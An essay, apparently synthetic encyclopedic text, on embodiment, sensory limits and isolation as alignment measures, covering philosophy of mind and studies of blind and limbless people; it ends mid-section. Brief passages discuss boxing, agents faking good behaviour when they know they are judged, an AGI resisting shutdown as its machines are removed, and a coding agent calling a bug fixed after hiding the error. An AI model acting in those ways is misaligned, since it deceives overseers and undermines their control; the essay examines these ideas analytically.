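# Embodiment, sensory limits and isolation as alignment measures for AI systems

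## What restrictions are proposed, and what are they meant to achieve?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or can accept. Most of that effort goes into training systems to behave well or monitoring them while they run, but a few writers look instead at the conditions under which a system exists. People understand one another partly because they have similar bodies and senses, get hungry and tired in similar ways, and have no direct access to other minds. An AI system under similar limits might be easier to understand, and so easier to align.

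Present AI systems are far less restricted than people. A person has one body, in one place at a time, and learns about the world through sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste. She needs sleep after about sixteen hours awake, and to know what a friend is thinking she has to ask, or guess from the friend's face. A company can simultaneously run thousands of copies of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on networked servers in several countries. Each copy takes in text, and often images and sound, far faster than any person could, and none gets tired. Given the right software, one copy can pass its results directly to another in less time than a person needs to finish a sentence.

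### Basic concepts

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer, so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. The result is a file of numbers, which anyone who holds it can copy exactly and run in as many copies as their machines can support.

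On its own a model only produces output. To make it act, developers surround it with software that connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes or the controls of a robot arm. So there are two places to intervene. A developer can take the browser away, which leaves the weights as they were, or can retrain the weights and leave the browser in place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the corresponding strategies capability control and motivation selection: limiting what an AI can do, and shaping what it wants. ("Wants" is shorthand here for the goals that a system's behaviour tends to serve, whether or not it feels any desire.)

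Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on shaping. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character that the company trains its models towards. They generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, with a short list of absolute prohibitions as a backstop. Even the prohibitions work through training, so Claude's refusal to help build a biological weapon depends on that training having succeeded. By contrast, a computer with no network hardware cannot send an email, regardless of which model runs on it.

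"Embodiment" also covers two different things. External embodiment means having sensors and effectors, the parts through which a system perceives and acts. The system's world can be physical or simulated, so a video game character may have a body in this sense. Internal embodiment means monitoring and regulating one's own internal states, as animals do with hunger or fatigue. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* and criticize AI research for working almost entirely on the external kind. A warehouse robot that finds its way around shelves has external embodiment. It also has a little internal embodiment if it tracks its battery and changes its plans when the charge runs low.

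### The four measures, and who wants them

The first measure is to give the system a human-like body, in a robot or a simulation, with sensors and effectors arranged roughly as a person's are, so that it meets objects at human scale and can do roughly what a person can with them. Minai comes close to proposing this in *Bounded Alignment* (2025). He wants designers to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a living agent, more like animals. The aim is for these agents and humans to form adequate theories of mind for each other, so that each can infer what the other believes, wants and intends. He thinks this requires more than a humanoid body, and that the agents should also resemble animals in how they process information, what drives they have and how they develop from simple beginnings.

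Restricting sensor channels means limiting the ways a system can receive information. A developer might remove infrared cameras and live data feeds, or allow one camera instead of a thousand. Jacob Cannell gives the fullest example in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He imagines AI agents growing up in a simulated world, with senses fitted to that world's physics. He suggests that an agent raised in a cartoon would see only a cartoon reality and have no reason to think ours was the real one. Other safety researchers have considered hiding particular facts from a system, such as how its reward is calculated, to make cheating harder. Both restrictions are meant to keep the system from learning something. Making its words easier to interpret might require different restrictions.

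A rest cycle is a recurring period in which a system stops acting and stops taking in new input. This measure has the least support. In a footnote, Cannell says that brains record experiences by day and retrain on them at night, and that his agents could do the same on a larger scale, using the experiences of many copies of themselves. That would make learning more efficient, but it would also pool the memories of many lives in one mind, which human sleep doesn't do. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a summary of later work by Kadambi's group, includes fatigue among the bodily states that people monitor and AI systems lack. But the researchers propose persistent internal signals for things like uncertainty and processing load, which need not copy human biology, and they don't ask for scheduled rest.

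The last restriction, isolation, means running a system without access to networks, to other AI systems, or to knowledge of the outside world. These limits can be applied separately. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection may still have learned a great deal about the internet from its training text. Isolation has the longest history of the four restrictions, mostly under the name "boxing". The computer scientist Stuart Russell supported a version of it in 2019, writing that if superintelligence were known to be a decade away, developers should build a question-answering system with no internet access rather than a general-purpose agent.

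No one appears to have proposed all four restrictions together, but Cannell comes nearest. His agents live in virtual, more or less humanoid bodies, perceive only their simulated world, and know nothing of ours. They have no words for computation or simulation, and their world has magic in place of technology. Cannell proposes these conditions so that human judges can test which designs produce altruism. Agents who don't know they are being judged have no reason to fake good behaviour. The judges would also read the agents' thoughts with inspection tools, so they would not have to rely on what the agents told them. Once a design had proved itself, developers would train it again outside the simulation, which Cannell says is just one more training run. The AI that people eventually dealt with would therefore not have to live under the limits.

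Minai is dismissive of external controls and calls kill switches "both counterproductive and futile". He expects future agents to be numerous, self-contained and free to move about the world, connecting to large models in the cloud much as people use the internet. He makes the most direct argument from mutual understanding, but he does not want isolation, and the most elaborate isolation scheme is not meant to produce understanding. Anyone who favours combining embodiment, sensory limits and isolation therefore has to rely on arguments made for other purposes.

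### Embodiment as a safety feature: the 2025 forum essay

One short text, *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* (Atoz Studio, 2025), treats bodily limits as a general safety principle. It is a speculative post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much informal writing on alignment appears. Its author calls it a philosophical thought experiment, and it contains no experiments or engineering proposal. The forum's *Embodiment* index lists it, under an earlier title, as a two-minute read with no comments. It is worth discussing because it states an intuition that longer papers tend to leave implicit.

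Atoz Studio suggests that developers, in pursuing AI that needs less hardware and power and can spread across networks, may be removing natural limits that keep an intelligence comprehensible and local. A body imposes two such limits.

One limit is on experience. Having senses and living in one place and one moment at a time restrict consciousness to a bounded stream. People can grasp the idea of a quasar but cannot feel or be one. A mind without such a filter might have experience on a scale alien to us, termed "cosmic sentience", and so be beyond our understanding. The other limit is on agency. Someone who wants to move a cup has to send signals along nerves, contract muscles and overcome the cup's inertia. A mind made of pure information might act on its will far more widely because it would have none of these buffers.

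Atoz Studio describes embodiment as a gradient. AI that runs on a phone, in a car or in a factory robot is towards the embodied end, and a model spread over a network with no single point of origin or control is towards the other. Atoz Studio asks researchers to question the drive towards maximal disembodiment and to consider embodiment as a deliberate design principle. The proposal explicitly stops short of requiring every AGI to live in a single humanoid robot, which the essay treats as "one extreme solution".

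The claim about experience assumes, without argument, that AI systems have experience and that this experience expands without a body. A weaker version needs no premise about consciousness. A system that takes in a thousand data streams at once may act on grounds that no human observer can follow. The claim about agency is stronger, but "unmediated" overstates it, because software acts through machines, passwords, permissions and other people's servers, and an operator can block any of these. It is true, though, that these digital buffers are easier to remove than muscles.

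The essay's gradient treats phones inconsistently, first as part of the slide towards unconstrained intelligence and then as an example of local embodiment. Both descriptions are partly right, because efficiency lets a model fit on a single device and also lets a company run a million copies. Running a model on a local device also restricts it less than the essay suggests. A model on a phone with an internet connection can send the same emails as one in a data centre, so if the worry is reach, the connection matters more than the location.

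### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The essay's limit on experience is supposed to keep a mind comprehensible, and its limit on agency is supposed to keep the mind manageable. A restriction can also be imposed in the hope that a system might come to want something different.

Intelligibility is the degree to which people can correctly work out what a system means and why it acts. The word "correctly" matters because a robot with a friendly face may make people feel they understand it while they misread it completely, in which case the face has made matters worse. Capability is what the system can do. Motivation is what it wants, in the sense given above.

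Disconnecting a language model from the network reduces its capability, but it doesn't serve the other two aims, which are to make the model's outputs easier to understand and to change its goals. Suppose a hospital runs a model on a computer with no network connection. The model can no longer email a patient, copy itself to another server or look anything up, but its weights are the same as before. If it writes that a patient is "stable", a doctor is no better able to tell what the model is basing that word on, and any goals that training left in the model are still there.

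Other measures aim to shape a system's motivation. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) argue that living things come to care for others because they are vulnerable, mortal and part of a physical environment, and that the same conditions could produce care in artificial agents. They hope embodiment would also help systems generalise, meaning perform competently in situations unlike those seen in training, but neither effect would guarantee that people could understand what a system said.

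Giving a language model hands lets it do things it could not do before, so embodiment is a restriction only if the body replaces other means of acting, such as network access. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI in physical machines, call the safety implications of embodiment "largely unknown" and warn that it may make systems harder to shut off, to test in confinement and to return to an earlier version. A body could make a system somewhat easier to understand but also harder to control.

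Training on human writing may also make an AI intelligible to people, even without a body. Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because human writing makes up so much of its training, though this is an expectation rather than a measured result. Still, advocates of shared limits need to show that a body or a restricted set of senses adds understanding beyond what this training already provides.

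The aims can also conflict. In a thought experiment, *Selfhood as Scarcity*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer fabkosta (2026) imagines an AGI running on so many computers that losing one matters as little to it as the death of a few cells does to a person. As people shut the machines down, each remaining one matters more, and the system gains a reason to resist. Confining a system to one place would then reduce what it can do but make its motives more dangerous. The argument is contestable because it assumes the system already values its own continuation, and such a system might well guard its spare machines from the start. But if the argument is even partly right, the single mortal body that Christov-Moore and colleagues recommend as a source of care could also give the system a reason to defend itself.

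## Why might a mind with a different body be hard to understand?

Anyone who wants to give AI systems human-like limits has to assume that people find it hard to interpret a mind with a very different body. Philosophers and biologists have argued for versions of that assumption since the early twentieth century, mostly about animals. Their texts support it less directly than their reputation suggests, because several concern private experience or social customs and don't settle whether people could understand what an alien creature said.

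### Wittgenstein's lion

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He gave no argument for this claim, but the book's account of language seems to explain it.

On Wittgenstein's account, words have meaning through their use in shared activities such as giving orders, reporting events or telling jokes. He calls this background of shared activities and reactions a form of life. When a child hurts himself and cries, for example, adults teach him to use words such as "pain" where before he only cried. The lesson works because the child and the adults already react to injury in much the same way. An explorer learning an unknown language also depends on common reactions. She works out which sounds are orders by watching one person speak and another obey or refuse. Wittgenstein calls the common behaviour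 of mankind "the system of reference" for interpreting an unknown language.

A lion would give the explorer fewer clues, and an AI system that never flinches, eats or hurries might give her fewer still. This is the natural way to apply Wittgenstein's remark about the lion to machines, but scholars disagree about whether he meant anything like this. Schroeder (2018) reviews the rival readings in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker take Wittgenstein to mean that a lion's life is too different from ours for any of its noises to count as speech. Hanjo Glock thinks lions might have a language of growls and roars that we could never learn. Schroeder rejects both readings and argues that Wittgenstein was thinking about how we understand a creature, whatever language it speaks.

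A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs its predecessor fathered. Schroeder says we would find the killing just as strange if the lion told us in plain words that it was about to do it. On this reading, Wittgenstein was arguing against the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on inside them, since the talking lion hides nothing and we still don't understand it.

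Wittgenstein describes a traveller who masters the language of a country with strange traditions but still cannot understand its people. In a 1948 manuscript, he gave Englishwomen as an example of people whom Europeans may feel they will never understand. Englishwomen have human bodies and senses, so sharing these was not enough for the understanding he had in mind.

Schroeder notes that understanding a person can mean predicting what she will do, or seeing how her actions make sense given her aims. It can also mean having enough in common with her to imagine doing the same. In a Monty Python sketch, a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". Customers can predict this without knowing why he does it. With AI systems, predictions and reasons matter most. A hospital that uses an AI to schedule operations needs to know why it postponed one, but nobody there has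 to feel that they would have done the same. A human-like body might help most with this last kind of understanding.

### Experience, perception and action

Thomas Nagel argues in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that we can form no more than a "schematic conception" of a bat's experience. Most bats find their way by sonar, using the echoes of their high-pitched shrieks to detect the distance, size, shape and motion of things around them. We have no sense that works like this. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but she would learn only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. We may believe that a bat feels some version of pain or hunger without being able to conceive how these feel to the bat. Nagel adds that blind people who detect nearby objects by tapping a cane and listening could perhaps imagine a bat's sonar a little better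 than the rest of us.

A listener can understand what a speaker means without knowing what the speaker's experience is like. A man cannot know what labour pains are like, but when his wife says they have started, he knows what she means and what to do. Nagel says that the experience of a person born deaf and blind is inaccessible to him, but he doesn't suggest that he would fail to understand such a person's statements.

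He also imagines a Martian scientist without vision, who could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon but would never grasp the human concept of it, which is tied to how lightning looks. The Martian and a farmer could presumably still agree that lightning had struck the barn. So two speakers can exchange a good deal of information even if they lack each other's experience and some of each other's concepts.

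Words that report experience, such as "pain" or "lonely", are harder to interpret. If an AI system has no experiences, it has no inner life for us to misunderstand, but we may still misread what its use of those words indicates.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the parts of the world that a creature can sense and act on. His best-known example is the female tick, which is guided by only a smell, a temperature and a texture. She has no eyes, and waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which mammals give off from their skin. Then she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she crawls about until she feels a patch without hair, then bores in and drinks.

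*Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) identifies two senses in which Uexküll used the word "Umwelt". In the outer sense, an Umwelt is the set of things that an animal can perceive and that matter to it, which scientists can study by experiment. In the inner sense, it is a private world of experience that nobody else can enter. Uexküll thought humans were closed off from one another in this way too. If such privacy prevented understanding, people could not understand each other either, so the inner sense does little to explain why machines would be especially hard to understand. The outer sense is more useful here, because an engineer can list what a system's sensors register and what its software lets it do.

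Uexküll also thought that animals perceive objects as offering them actions. Feiten links this idea historically to affordances, a term central to the work of the American psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is a possibility for action that depends on both the environment and the kind of body acting in it. For example, an adult can climb a flight of stairs, but the same stairs may be a barrier to a baby who has just learned to crawl.

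### Minai's argument from affordances to values

Minai uses affordances to explain why we might be unable to agree on values with artificial agents. What he calls an agent's "specific form" includes its outward shape and everything inside it that processes information, down to the cells or circuits. This form and the agent's environment together determine its affordances. As the agent acts and learns, it builds a model of its world in terms of what it can perceive and do there. It also has drives, as an animal has hunger and curiosity. The model and the drives make it prefer some situations and actions to others, and Minai holds that these preferences implicitly define its values.

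An agent with very different affordances would model the world differently and prefer different things. Minai expects that we would typically have no common framework for agreeing on values with such an agent, much as we have none with other animals. People understand each other fairly easily because they share a biology, a bodily form and many experiences. We can at least guess at the motives of animals. We understand why a bee stings someone who swats at it, because we too fight back when attacked. Advanced artificial agents might share neither our biology nor the dangers we face. They could copy their own minds and access computer networks directly, and they would not age as animals do. Minai adds that their forms may vary so much that they don't even share a world with one another.

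This is why Minai wants agents and humans to have adequate theories of mind for each other, which he thinks would make communication easier and the agents more open to correction. He aims for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect roughly the same of a decent person or a trained dog, and he thinks anything stricter would conflict with the abilities that make an agent useful.

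Bees are a problem for the argument that a different body makes a mind hard to understand. A bee sees ultraviolet light, has six legs and lives in a colony of thousands, but Minai says we understand why it stings. This seems to be because we recognise the drive to defend oneself and can see that someone swatted at the bee. If that is enough, familiar drives may help us understand a mind more than a familiar body does, and a robot with a human face but no recognisable drives could be more puzzling than an insect.

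### The case as a set of premises

Laid out in order, the case depends on these claims:

1. An agent's body and environment fix what it can perceive and do.
2. What an agent can perceive and do shapes its concepts and values.
3. People can understand what a speaker means, and agree with it about values, only if they share most of its concepts.
4. Advanced AI systems will perceive and act in ways very unlike ours.

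If all four are true, people will often misunderstand advanced AI systems. Changing the systems' bodies would help only if a further claim is true:

5. A system with a human-like body, senses and needs would share enough of our concepts to prevent the misunderstanding.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of "affordance", and it makes bodies less important than they first appear, because tools create affordances too. Without getting a new body, a rescuer can use an infrared camera to find a lost hiker in the dark, and a language model can use a browser to book a flight.

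Premise 2, that affordances shape concepts and values, is plausible, but how much they do so is unclear. People often cite Wittgenstein in support of it, but near the end of *Philosophical Investigations* he says he is not putting forward the hypothesis that people would have different concepts if certain facts of nature were different. He says only that someone who believes our concepts are the absolutely correct ones should imagine such facts changed, and other ways of forming concepts will then make sense to him. A causal claim about bodies and concepts needs other evidence, such as studies of blind people and of neural networks.

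Language may explain some of what the argument attributes to bodies. Wittgenstein remarks that we say a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow. The dog has no way of talking about tomorrow, and human hands would not give it one. But Williams argues in *The Human Form of Life* that mastery of language cannot be separated from our animal nature. She points out that even measuring with a metre stick takes a flexible hand, hand-eye coordination and a back that bends. A system could learn from text that a room is four metres long without any of these. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it would then mean quite the same thing by "four metres" as a carpenter does.

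People with the same kind of body often disagree about values. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), who apply Wittgenstein's philosophy to AI alignment, cite the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Most agreed on saving humans over animals, but people in one cluster of countries preferred sparing women much more strongly than people elsewhere did. Having human bodies may make some agreement possible, but values evidently also depend a good deal on culture.

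### How much do speakers have to share?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a well-known reason to doubt that any speaker could be completely impossible for us to understand. He imagined an interpreter who has no dictionary and doesn't know what the speaker believes, and he called her task radical interpretation. She can observe which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. If he says the same thing every time it starts to rain, she guesses that it means "it's raining". To get further, she has to assume that most of his beliefs are true and reasonably consistent, since otherwise almost any sentence could mean almost anything. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

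Davidson then considered whether different creatures might have radically different sets of concepts, or conceptual schemes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he associated a scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language that we could not translate at all. It is hard to see why we would call it a language, since any evidence that we could not interpret a creature's noises would also be evidence that they were not speech.

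Wittgenstein had imagined a similar case, a people whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do, although their activities fall into confusion if someone gags them. He says there is not enough regularity for us to call it language.

Critics reply that understanding a language differs from translating it. A child learns her first language without translating it from anything. An adult who lived long enough among alien speakers might learn their language in the same way and then find that parts of it have no English translation. But even if Davidson is right, he rules out only a total failure of understanding, and users of AI systems mostly need to worry about small failures. A coding agent's report may be perfectly clear except that it says a bug is "fixed" when the programmer would say that the agent had hidden the error message.

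Davidson's account of interpretation partly supports the advocates of shared senses. His interpreter can match a speaker's sentences to circumstances, such as rain, only because both of them can perceive those circumstances. If an AI system is responding to data feeds that she cannot see, she cannot match its sentences in this way. That is a good reason to want common access to what the system is talking about, but a screen displaying the relevant feed might provide it as well as a new body for the system would.

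Instructions raise a similar problem because they never spell out every case they apply to. Wittgenstein observed that any action can be made to fit a rule under some interpretation. People follow signposts in the usual way because they have learned a custom. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues from this that a machine may interpret a rule in a way that is valid but that we would never accept.

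Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya give the example of an AI that is told to pack oranges into a space as efficiently as possible and squeezes them to fit more in. People seldom do this, which they explain by saying that common training and a shared psychological, social and cultural background lead people to use rules in similar ways. Between people with enough shared background, even "leave the room and do not leave the room" can be understood as a request to leave mentally and stay physically. More precise instructions from programmers help, but some gap always remains. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya therefore want developers also to train machines on how people actually use rules in varied settings, with more diverse people contributing the data and the designs.

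This remedy involves no body. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya treat alignment as a match between what a machine does and what people expect of it, and set aside whether it has inner states like ours. If this view is right, premise 3 is too strong, because people and machines could coordinate without sharing most of their concepts, as long as they used words similarly in practice. However, good performance is evidence mainly about the kinds of cases someone has tried, so a system that has learned not to crush oranges might still crush peaches.

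Agreement about values probably requires some kind of common language. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) compares the alignment problem to delegation, such as taking a car to a mechanic. The owner cannot tell which repairs are necessary, and the mechanic may profit from unnecessary ones. The problem is mainly that one party knows things the other doesn't, so solving it requires a way to pass on information, and LaCroix thinks language is uniquely good at this. He concludes that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. It is not sufficient, since a dishonest mechanic may share the owner's language and concepts and still recommend unnecessary repairs.

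### Are language models outsiders?

Premise 4, that AI systems will be very unlike us, is less clearly true of language models. A language model's hardware resembles no living thing, but its training text is full of people giving orders, making jokes, complaining and consoling one another. On Wittgenstein's view of meaning, someone could argue that the model has learned how to use words and so already takes part in human practices. Wittgenstein imagined adding speech to a lion, whereas a language model is trained on human language from the start, which strengthens the case that human writing alone could make it intelligible to us.

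One objection is that using words involves more than putting them in the right order. *Witgenstein's influence on artificial intelligence* (2023) points out that Wittgenstein rejected a simple one-to-one link between words and objects, but never suggested that language could be studied apart from reality. Word2vec and BERT, which learn only from text, were built as if it could be. Those models are old now, and many current systems also take in images and sound and act through software tools. That meets part of the objection, but no language model learned the word "pain" as a child might, as something to say instead of crying.

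A shared vocabulary can also hide a difference in meaning. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) gives the example of a user who talks about "fairness" and a model that adopts the word. The two may apply it by quite different criteria, and if the model just gives way when the user insists, the user never finds out. The paper recommends what it calls repair, in which a model that changes its position gives a specific reason, such as a consideration the user had overlooked. The user can then see how the model was applying the word.

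Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and denies that language models are participants in human practices at all. A person who says "I'll be there at five" makes a commitment, and others can hold her to it. A model can produce the same sentence, but on Fenoglio's account only the humans in the exchange set the standards and answer for what happens. Making the model more capable or giving it a body would not change this, since Fenoglio says that no feature of a system's design can give it a participant's standing. He leaves open whether future institutions could.

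If he is right, giving a machine a body to make it a full partner in conversation is a mistake. But his point is more about responsibility than intelligibility. People routinely read barometers correctly, though a barometer makes no commitments. They could learn to read a language model's outputs in the same way, provided the outputs vary reliably with whatever they are supposed to indicate.

Even so, familiar language may lead people to misunderstand a model without noticing. People who heard a lion explain why it killed cubs would know they were dealing with something strange, but they get much less warning from a model that writes like a helpful colleague.

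### Could a machine share the human form of life?

Premise 5, that human-like bodies would bring enough shared concepts, assumes that a machine can share our form of life. In *Artificial Forms of Life*, Sunday Grève (2023) argues that it can. He interprets a form of life as a pattern of activity. We know the human pattern from living people, but he sees no reason why something non-living could not follow it.

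Sunday Grève imagines a history in which humanoid robots have always lived among humans, in roughly equal numbers. They digest food and reproduce, and for thousands of years nobody detects a difference. When someone discovers that half the population runs on silicon, neither half has a good reason to conclude that the other was never intelligent or conscious, because words such as "intelligent" developed to describe both. Our own words, he says, also developed among people who knew next to nothing about brains. He doubts that you would infer that your best friend had never been conscious if your friend's head popped open over dinner, full of wires, and your friend calmly explained the situation.

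The philosopher John Searle thought we should draw that inference. Once we knew what was inside such a robot, he wrote, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He and Sunday Grève disagree about whether the robot has a mind, but advocates of embodiment don't need to settle this. In the imagined history, people understand the robots perfectly well either way, because nobody can tell robots and humans apart. That is an assumption of the story, so the story cannot show that an actual robot with a human-like body would be easy to understand.

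It also sets a very high standard. The robots need near-perfect versions of human bodily functions, including sweating, drunkenness, sleep and puberty, as well as human limits on memory and speed of thought. Sunday Grève considers such a machine scientifically plausible but finds it hard to believe that anyone would want to build one.

On his account, a behavior copied from human life does not mean the same thing without the rest of that life. A dog trained to howl on cue would not be pretending to be in pain, because it lacks the rest of the life in which humans pretend. A dog's fear resembles human fear but is not a part of it. By the same reasoning, a robot that lay down for eight hours every night would not learn from that what people mean by "tired".

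Some resemblance to humans may still help people understand a mind with a different body. Sunday Grève accepts that describing dogs in human psychological terms works to some extent, and someone who sees a dog cower can often predict what it will do next. A robot that slowed down and drooped as its battery ran low would let people make similar predictions. If it drooped on a timer, people would be just as quick to think its battery was low, and they would be wrong.

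Premises 2, 4 and 5 are empirical. Researchers can investigate how far bodies and senses shape concepts and values, and how far systems trained on human writing differ from people in how they use words. They can also test whether a human-like body makes a system easier to interpret by measuring how often people correctly work out what it means. Premise 1 is mostly a matter of definition. Premise 3 is partly philosophical, since no experiment would settle whether we could recognise a wholly untranslatable speaker as a speaker. But researchers can study how much people and a machine need to share before the programmer can tell a fixed bug from a hidden one.

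## Do different senses and bodies lead to different concepts?

John Locke thought that a man born blind could learn to say that marigolds are yellow without understanding what he was saying. The man might think, for example, that yellow was a texture. If Locke was right, anyone who lacks one of our senses also lacks the concepts that go with it, and a machine with no senses would lack many of our concepts. Psychologists can test part of this by studying people born without sight, or without arms or hands.

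### People born blind

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles of animals with similar shapes, then did the same for skin texture and for colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, and they correlated the blind group's figures with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, from least to most alike, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

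The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Both groups separated birds, sea animals and four-legged land animals when they sorted by shape. When they sorted by colour, the sighted participants consistently put the polar bear, sheep and swan in a white pile and the pig and flamingo in a pink one. The blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than learning it from sighted people's descriptions. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is. Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, which blind people should know best if they relied mainly on descriptions, because it is the easiest of the three to describe. The sighted participants mostly labelled their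 colour piles with the same one or two words, whereas their descriptions of shape were long and varied from person to person.

The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted participants said skin. When asked which animal had the most different shape out of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear, 70% of the sighted group chose the wolf and 63% of the blind group chose the gorilla. Inference made the blind participants more accurate about sharks, whose scales are too fine to see easily. Of the blind participants, 55% said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted.

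A later study from Bedny's group examined colour, Locke's own subject. The researchers asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to name the colours of common objects, and to judge how likely two randomly chosen examples of the same object were to be the same colour. The blind participants were less likely to know a particular object's colour but, as the National Eye Institute (2021) explains in its summary, they understood that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why. Both groups also thought two stop signs much more likely to match than two cars, since a stop sign's colour is part of how it works. They made much the same judgments about invented objects, so the blind participants cannot just have been repeating facts they had heard.

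Locke was therefore wrong about understanding, although partly right about the facts. Blind people even share some of sighted people's odder associations with colours. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, and *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age do too, though less strongly.

People can also know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes earlier work in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. Similarly, a language model can state that strawberries are red, but colour might not play the same part in its other judgments as it does in ours.

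The concepts of blind and sighted people seem to differ most for things that are hard to learn about without sight. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted people acted out words without speaking. Blind participants produced relatively fewer gestures for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but the groups did not differ for objects that people pick up and use. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people also disagree more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. Even so, the blind participants' brains showed distinct patterns of activity for living things.

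These results are encouraging for understanding systems with unfamiliar senses, but the participants had a great deal in common. They lived in the same culture, spoke the same language, and had hands, appetites and childhoods. Blindness also changes more than the brain's visual input. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* points out that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language and may give them extra capacity for it. The studies therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that people who lack one sense can share most of their concepts with others who are like them in nearly every other way.

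### People born without arms or hands

When you watch someone play the guitar, your brain activates some of the motor areas you would use to play it yourself. Some neuroscientists think this internal imitation, called motor simulation, is how we understand what others are doing. If so, people born without hands should find it hard to recognise what others do with theirs.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, argued that people can recognise actions perfectly well without simulating the movements in their own motor system. They partly changed their minds after testing more people for *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), which compared eight people born with missing or severely reduced upper limbs with 27 people who had typical limbs. In one experiment,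 an actress mimed 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors, and the researchers showed more of each video in steps until the viewer could name the action. The people without typical upper limbs needed a median of 4.3 steps and the others 4.7, so they did not need to see more of the videos.

Another experiment showed the actor only as 12 moving dots marking the main joints. Seven of the eight participants had legs, so the researchers could compare actions these participants could imitate with actions they could not. They recognised a median of 18 out of 20 leg actions, but only 10 out of 20 arm actions. The comparison group's medians were 17 and 14. Nearly everyone recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary videos, so the difficulty came from the dots.

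Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it, and that imitation may help when the view is poor. On this account, the body plays a modest role in recognising actions. The participants had watched other people use their hands throughout their lives, and this was enough for them to recognise hand actions when the view was good.

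The same researchers had also tested how people process verbs for actions they have never performed. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2019), two people with severely reduced upper limbs decided as fast as they could whether verbs referred to concrete or abstract actions. One of them writes with his feet but cannot use a hammer or a saw. If understanding a verb depends on having performed the action, the two should have had more trouble with verbs for actions they had never performed, such as shovelling, than with verbs for actions they had. The researchers compared them with 20 people who had performed all of these actions and detected no difference.

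The study had only two participants, which is a very small sample. Someone could also classify "shovel" as concrete with only a rough idea of what shovelling involves, so the study cannot rule out differences in detail like those between blind and sighted people. But it does count against the strong claim that people need to have performed an action to understand the word for it.

### Which human concepts do language models recover?

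Language models lack far more than any of these people do, but they have also processed far more text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used language models to estimate how much of our concepts can be learned from language. Large numbers of people had already rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales, and the researchers had four models rate the same words under matching instructions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

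Seven of the scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings a picture to mind. Six measured how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the torso. People disagree on these ratings, so the researchers used the agreement between one person and another as their benchmark.

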